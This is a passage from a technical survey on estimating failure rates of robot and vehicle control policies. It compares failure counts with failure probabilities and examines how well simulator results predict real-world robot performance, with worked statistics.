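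Other studies use different standards for what is possible. Uesato and colleagues took their standing poses from episodes in which another trained policy had stayed upright. Liu, Yan and colleagues excluded cases where avoiding a crash required harder braking than any human driver had managed in recorded traffic. The human standard is easy to explain to the public, but it may exclude crashes that a car could have avoided by stopping faster than a person.

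### What a count and a probability can support

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600 is a standard for assessing safety cases for self-driving vehicles. Failure counts and failure probabilities support different parts of a safety case.

Engineers can use a list of failures to find what caused them, restrict where the agent operates and build tests for later versions. But the number of failures on the list is a poor measure of risk, because it grows with the time spent searching. A fuzzer that runs for 24 hours instead of 12 will usually find more crashes in the same policy.

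A failure probability supports a claim such as "this policy falls in fewer than 1 in 10,000 deliveries". The claim holds for one version of the policy, one definition of failure and one distribution of conditions. It does not explain why the policy fails.

A discovered failure can set a lower limit on the failure probability if the tester knows how often its conditions occur. Suppose a search finds that a robot falls half the time when a heavy load, a wet floor and a late command coincide, and this combination appears in 1 in 1,000 deliveries in the operating logs. The failure probability per delivery is then at least 1 in 2,000, so the robot misses a target of 1 in 10,000. A search that finds no failures doesn't set an upper limit, and it is reassuring only to the extent that the same search method has found known failures in similar policies.

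Repairing a policy can reduce the number of failures a fuzzer finds without reducing the probability of failure. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on crashes that QDFuzz had found. When they ran QDFuzz again, it found 41.5% fewer crashes. But on a separate set of 1,000 random configurations, the number of failures rose from 16 to 19. That increase could easily be chance, but 15 of the 19 failures were in configurations that the original policy had handled, so the retraining had fixed most of the old failures and introduced about as many new ones. MDPFuzz, a fuzzer not used in the repair, found 31% more crashes in the retrained policy than in the original.

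SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes of the six methods, but after the policy was retrained on those crashes, all six methods found fewer, by between 2% and 80%. But the failure rate on the random configurations stayed at 1.6%. A developer who repairs a policy this way therefore needs a new random test before claiming that it fails less often, and has to restart the count of episodes without a failure from zero.

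## Do simulated tests predict failures on real machines?

A failure probability estimated in simulation applies to the conditions the tester sampled and the physics and images the simulator produced. It applies to a real machine only if the machine encounters similar conditions and loses about as much performance in each as its simulated copy does. For example, even a perfect model of ice is little use for testing a robot that only encounters wet tiles. If the tester has measured the friction of those tiles, the estimate will still be misleading if the simulator models the robot's motors incorrectly.

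### Where the ranges come from

Chen and colleagues set the second of four severity levels for their battery-inserting robot to the logged delay (83 milliseconds) and command error (0.020 radians). Their main grid has no level based on logged values. It changes motor strength and gravity by the same round percentages, although only motor strength is likely to vary that much in use.

Engineers can also use logs to estimate how often a condition occurs. Suppose half of a robot's commands arrive more than 83 milliseconds late and one in a hundred arrives more than 120 milliseconds late. An engineer who sets test severity levels at those two delays knows roughly how often real delays will exceed each level.

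Developers often mix measured and guessed settings. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone policy trained on images with a type of blur that the researchers chose because it best resembled the errors in outdoor tests. To represent both wind and inaccurate motors, they added 5% random noise to the drone's movement at each step. This noise is a poor substitute for a gust, because a gust pushes the same way for many steps, while independent errors of 5% average out to about 0.5% over 100 steps.

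For legged robots, *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes most of the mismatch between simulation and reality to motor behaviour and communication delays, and some to errors in modelling ground contact, so these are the quantities to log first.

### The same changes in simulation and on a robot arm

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same policies under the same changes in simulation and on real machines. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* using SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot-arm setups. They tuned the simulated joints until the arm followed the real arm's path, used photographs of the real scene as the background, and recoloured the simulated arm and objects to match the real ones.

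They ran about 1,500 episodes. For six policies on one of the robots, the correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.924 over three tasks, where 1 means that the results lie on a straight line. They also measured ranking mistakes with the *mean maximum rank violation*:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j].$$

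Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. Misordering two policies adds little to the metric if their real success rates are close. SIMPLER's value was 0.056, so averaged across policies, the worst misordering involved a gap of 5.6 percentage points in real success rate.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to natural robustness. Li and colleagues tested two of the policies while varying the background, lighting, table texture and camera position, and adding distracting objects. Camera position and table texture did the most harm both in simulation and on the real robot. New plain table colours lowered success by 4 points on the real robot and 2 in simulation, while patterned tables lowered it by 25 and 24. In simulation, another policy, Octo-Base, also appeared unusually sensitive to the look of the robot's arm. The researchers confirmed this on the real robot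 by wrapping its arm in gift paper.

The good agreement did not hold in a different setup. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot, using five newer vision-language-action models, nine tasks, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. SIMPLER's average correlation with the real results was only 0.402. The two results do not conflict, because the robot, tasks and models all differed from those in the original study, but a simulator evidently has to be checked again for each setup.

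The same study asks whether each simulator reveals the weaknesses that the real robot has. For each model, the least harmful type of change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. These are the averages over the five models:

| Type of change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
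| Layout of the scene | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Unfamiliar object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Not tested |
| *Average correlation with real success* | – | *0.785* | *0.725* | *0.402* |

VLA-Arena's correlation is almost as high as REALM's, but a developer who relied on VLA-Arena would work on layout when unfamiliar objects are the bigger problem. SIMPLER's column is harder to compare because its scale covers only three types of change. The correlations are also rough estimates, since with five policies a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99.

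The effects of some changes are easier to predict without a simulator. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to edit photographs from the robot's cameras, for example to add a person or turn the light blue. They measured how far each edited image lay from familiar ones in the policy's internal representation. The predicted failure rate is the share of edited images whose distance exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold so that the method gives the correct failure rate under nominal conditions.

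Researchers tested two policies on a real robot arm under 12 changes, with at least 20 trials for each. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings of the changes was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points, respectively. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would do far more harm than having a person stand nearby. On the real arm, the new height cut success from about 65% to about 10%.

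Majumdar and colleagues say the 19-point error is roughly within the noise expected from 20 trials. That seems generous, since chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points. The method also cannot detect changes that don't alter the image, such as a heavier object.

### Policies that learned in the simulator

Li and colleagues and Majumdar and colleagues tested policies trained by imitation on recordings of real robots, so the policies had never been trained in the simulator used to test them. A reinforcement learning policy has often trained in a simulator for millions of steps and may have learned to exploit that simulator's errors.

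In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained nine navigation policies by reinforcement learning and scanned a real room in three arrangements. They ran each policy 45 times in the room and 45 times in its simulated copy. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18.

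Much of the problem was that simulated robots slid along walls after hitting them, and policies had learned to use this as a shortcut. The real robot stopped on contact. After the researchers turned sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.844. They chose this setting using the same real runs that produced the 0.844, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. With only nine policies, its 95% interval is also wide, from about 0.4 to 0.97.

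Kadian and colleagues tested a model of the robot's movement errors, based on motion-capture recordings, at noise strengths from zero to full. Predictions were best with no noise. The researchers suggest that the model did not reflect conditions in their room, which is a reason to be cautious about borrowing measurements from another laboratory.

Agreement can be much closer when the simulator replays real data. Le, Posh and colleagues (2026), in *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers*, used reinforcement learning to tune a powered leg for three people with amputations. Their simulator replays each person's recorded hip movement and simulates only the knee and ankle. Simulated and real reward had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.997. The controller that worked best on the real leg was always among the simulator's top five of more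 than 5,000 candidates. However, the participants walked only on level ground at 0.8 metres per second. The method also assumes that the hip moves much the same way whatever the knee does, which would probably not hold during a stumble.

The evidence is less encouraging for safety limits. In tests by As and colleagues on a real car and a real four-legged robot, policies trained with constrained domain randomisation exceeded a safety limit that they had met in simulation.

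### Legs, loads and wind

Most matched tests change what the robot sees or which object it handles. There is little evidence for heavier loads, slippery floors, worn motors and wind, although most reinforcement learning benchmarks vary these conditions.

Hardware tests of legged robots tend to compare training methods on one course. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), the four-legged robot ANYmal-D crosses a 25-centimetre step and climbs stairs. According to the paper, policies that complete the same task may differ greatly in how they interact with the terrain, so success in simulation is an incomplete guide. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) measures the gap between simulation and hardware in more detail by comparing foot forces, speed and turning rate. Such measurements can locate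 an error in the simulator, but they do not show how likely the robot is to fall on a wet floor.

Wind is hard to reproduce both in simulation and in physical tests. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) trained and tested drone policies with five models of wind, from still air to detailed simulations of the atmosphere, at speeds up to 12 metres per second. Huang checked the simpler wind models against theory or certification standards before comparing controllers, which is a good way to calibrate the tests. The drone's limited ability to counteract the wind mattered more than how realistic the wind was. But the drones were simulated, so the tests cannot show whether a real one would fail at the same wind speed.

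Flight tests in real wind mostly show that a policy can cope. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) reports that a hovering drone adapted to real wind after two or three policy updates. Its initial training had included no such disturbance, and the real forces were more complex and unstable than the constant force in the simulated tests. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes real flights in wind and with an added load. The simulated and real results differed most in how far the drone drifted, which the researchers attribute mainly to an unreliable optical sensor. A simulated test that varied only wind and load would have missed that cause.

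The evidence lacks a study that tests several reinforcement-learning policies on real flying or walking robots, with many runs at several measured levels of wind, load or friction and matching runs in simulation.

### Right order, wrong rates

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still give the wrong success rates. Suppose it multiplies every real success rate by 0.6. Policies that succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time on the real machine then score 54%, 42% and 30% in simulation. The order is preserved and the correlation is 1. The simulator also underestimates drops in success. A change that lowers real success by 30 points, from 90% to 60%, lowers simulated success by only 18.

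Three recent projects, *DREAM* (2026), *SimFoundry* (2026) and *SO-101 Bench* (2026), show how large such errors can be. They test robot-arm policies, most of which learned from demonstrations:

| Test | Ranking of policies | Simulated success minus real success |
|---|---|---|
| *DREAM*, two tasks | No errors; correlations 0.98 and 0.99 | 0 to −14 points |
| *SimFoundry*, stacking dishes | No errors; correlation 0.88 | −36 to −66 points |
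| *SimFoundry*, storing a marker | No errors; correlation 0.92 | −32 to −44 points |
| *SO-101 Bench* | Comparisons between policies carry over | +9 to +31 points |

The error in simulated tests varies in both size and direction, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In *SO-101 Bench*, one model put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to push away.

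A simulator that ranks policies correctly is enough for choosing which one to develop further, but deciding whether a robot may work near people requires the absolute failure rate, because even the best-ranked policy may exceed the acceptable risk. A high correlation between simulated and real results for policies that succeed 30% to 90% of the time is weak evidence that the simulator can distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.1% one.

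A simulator that gets success rates wrong can still help find failures, since a tester can repeat each one on the real machine. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes how researchers at Google searched for unsafe behaviour inside a video-generating model that imitates a robot's surroundings, then reproduced what they found on the robot. The model underestimated success rates, but for the strongest policy its results across types of change had a correlation of 0.86 with results on the real robot.

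### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A few real trials can correct a biased simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run $n$ episodes both in reality, with result $Y_i$, and in simulation, with result $f_i$. They then add $N$ episodes in simulation alone. In its simplest form, the estimate of real success is

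$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

If the policy succeeds in 85 of 100 paired episodes in simulation but only 70 in reality, simulation overestimates its success rate by 15 percentage points. The method subtracts this gap from the success rate in the extra simulated episodes, so a rate of 88% gives an estimate of 73%. It also gives a valid confidence interval, as long as the tester draws all the episodes from the conditions in which the policy will be used. With two imitation-trained policies, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20% to 25%.

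The saving depends on how often simulation and reality agree on individual episodes, which correlation across policies does not measure. In *SO-101 Bench*, this agreement ranged from 56% to 91%, depending on the policy. At 91%, the difference $Y_i - f_i$ has a variance of at most 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the real results of a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, so the simulator helps. At 56%, the variance is at least 0.34, above the maximum of 0.25 for any yes-or-no result, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

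Rare failures are the hardest to predict from simulation. If 100 paired trials all agree, simulation and reality could still disagree in up to 3% of episodes by the 3/N rule. A simulated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then support only the claim that the real rate is below about 3%. Lowering the limit on disagreement to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 real trials without a disagreement, as many as testing the machine without a simulator would take.
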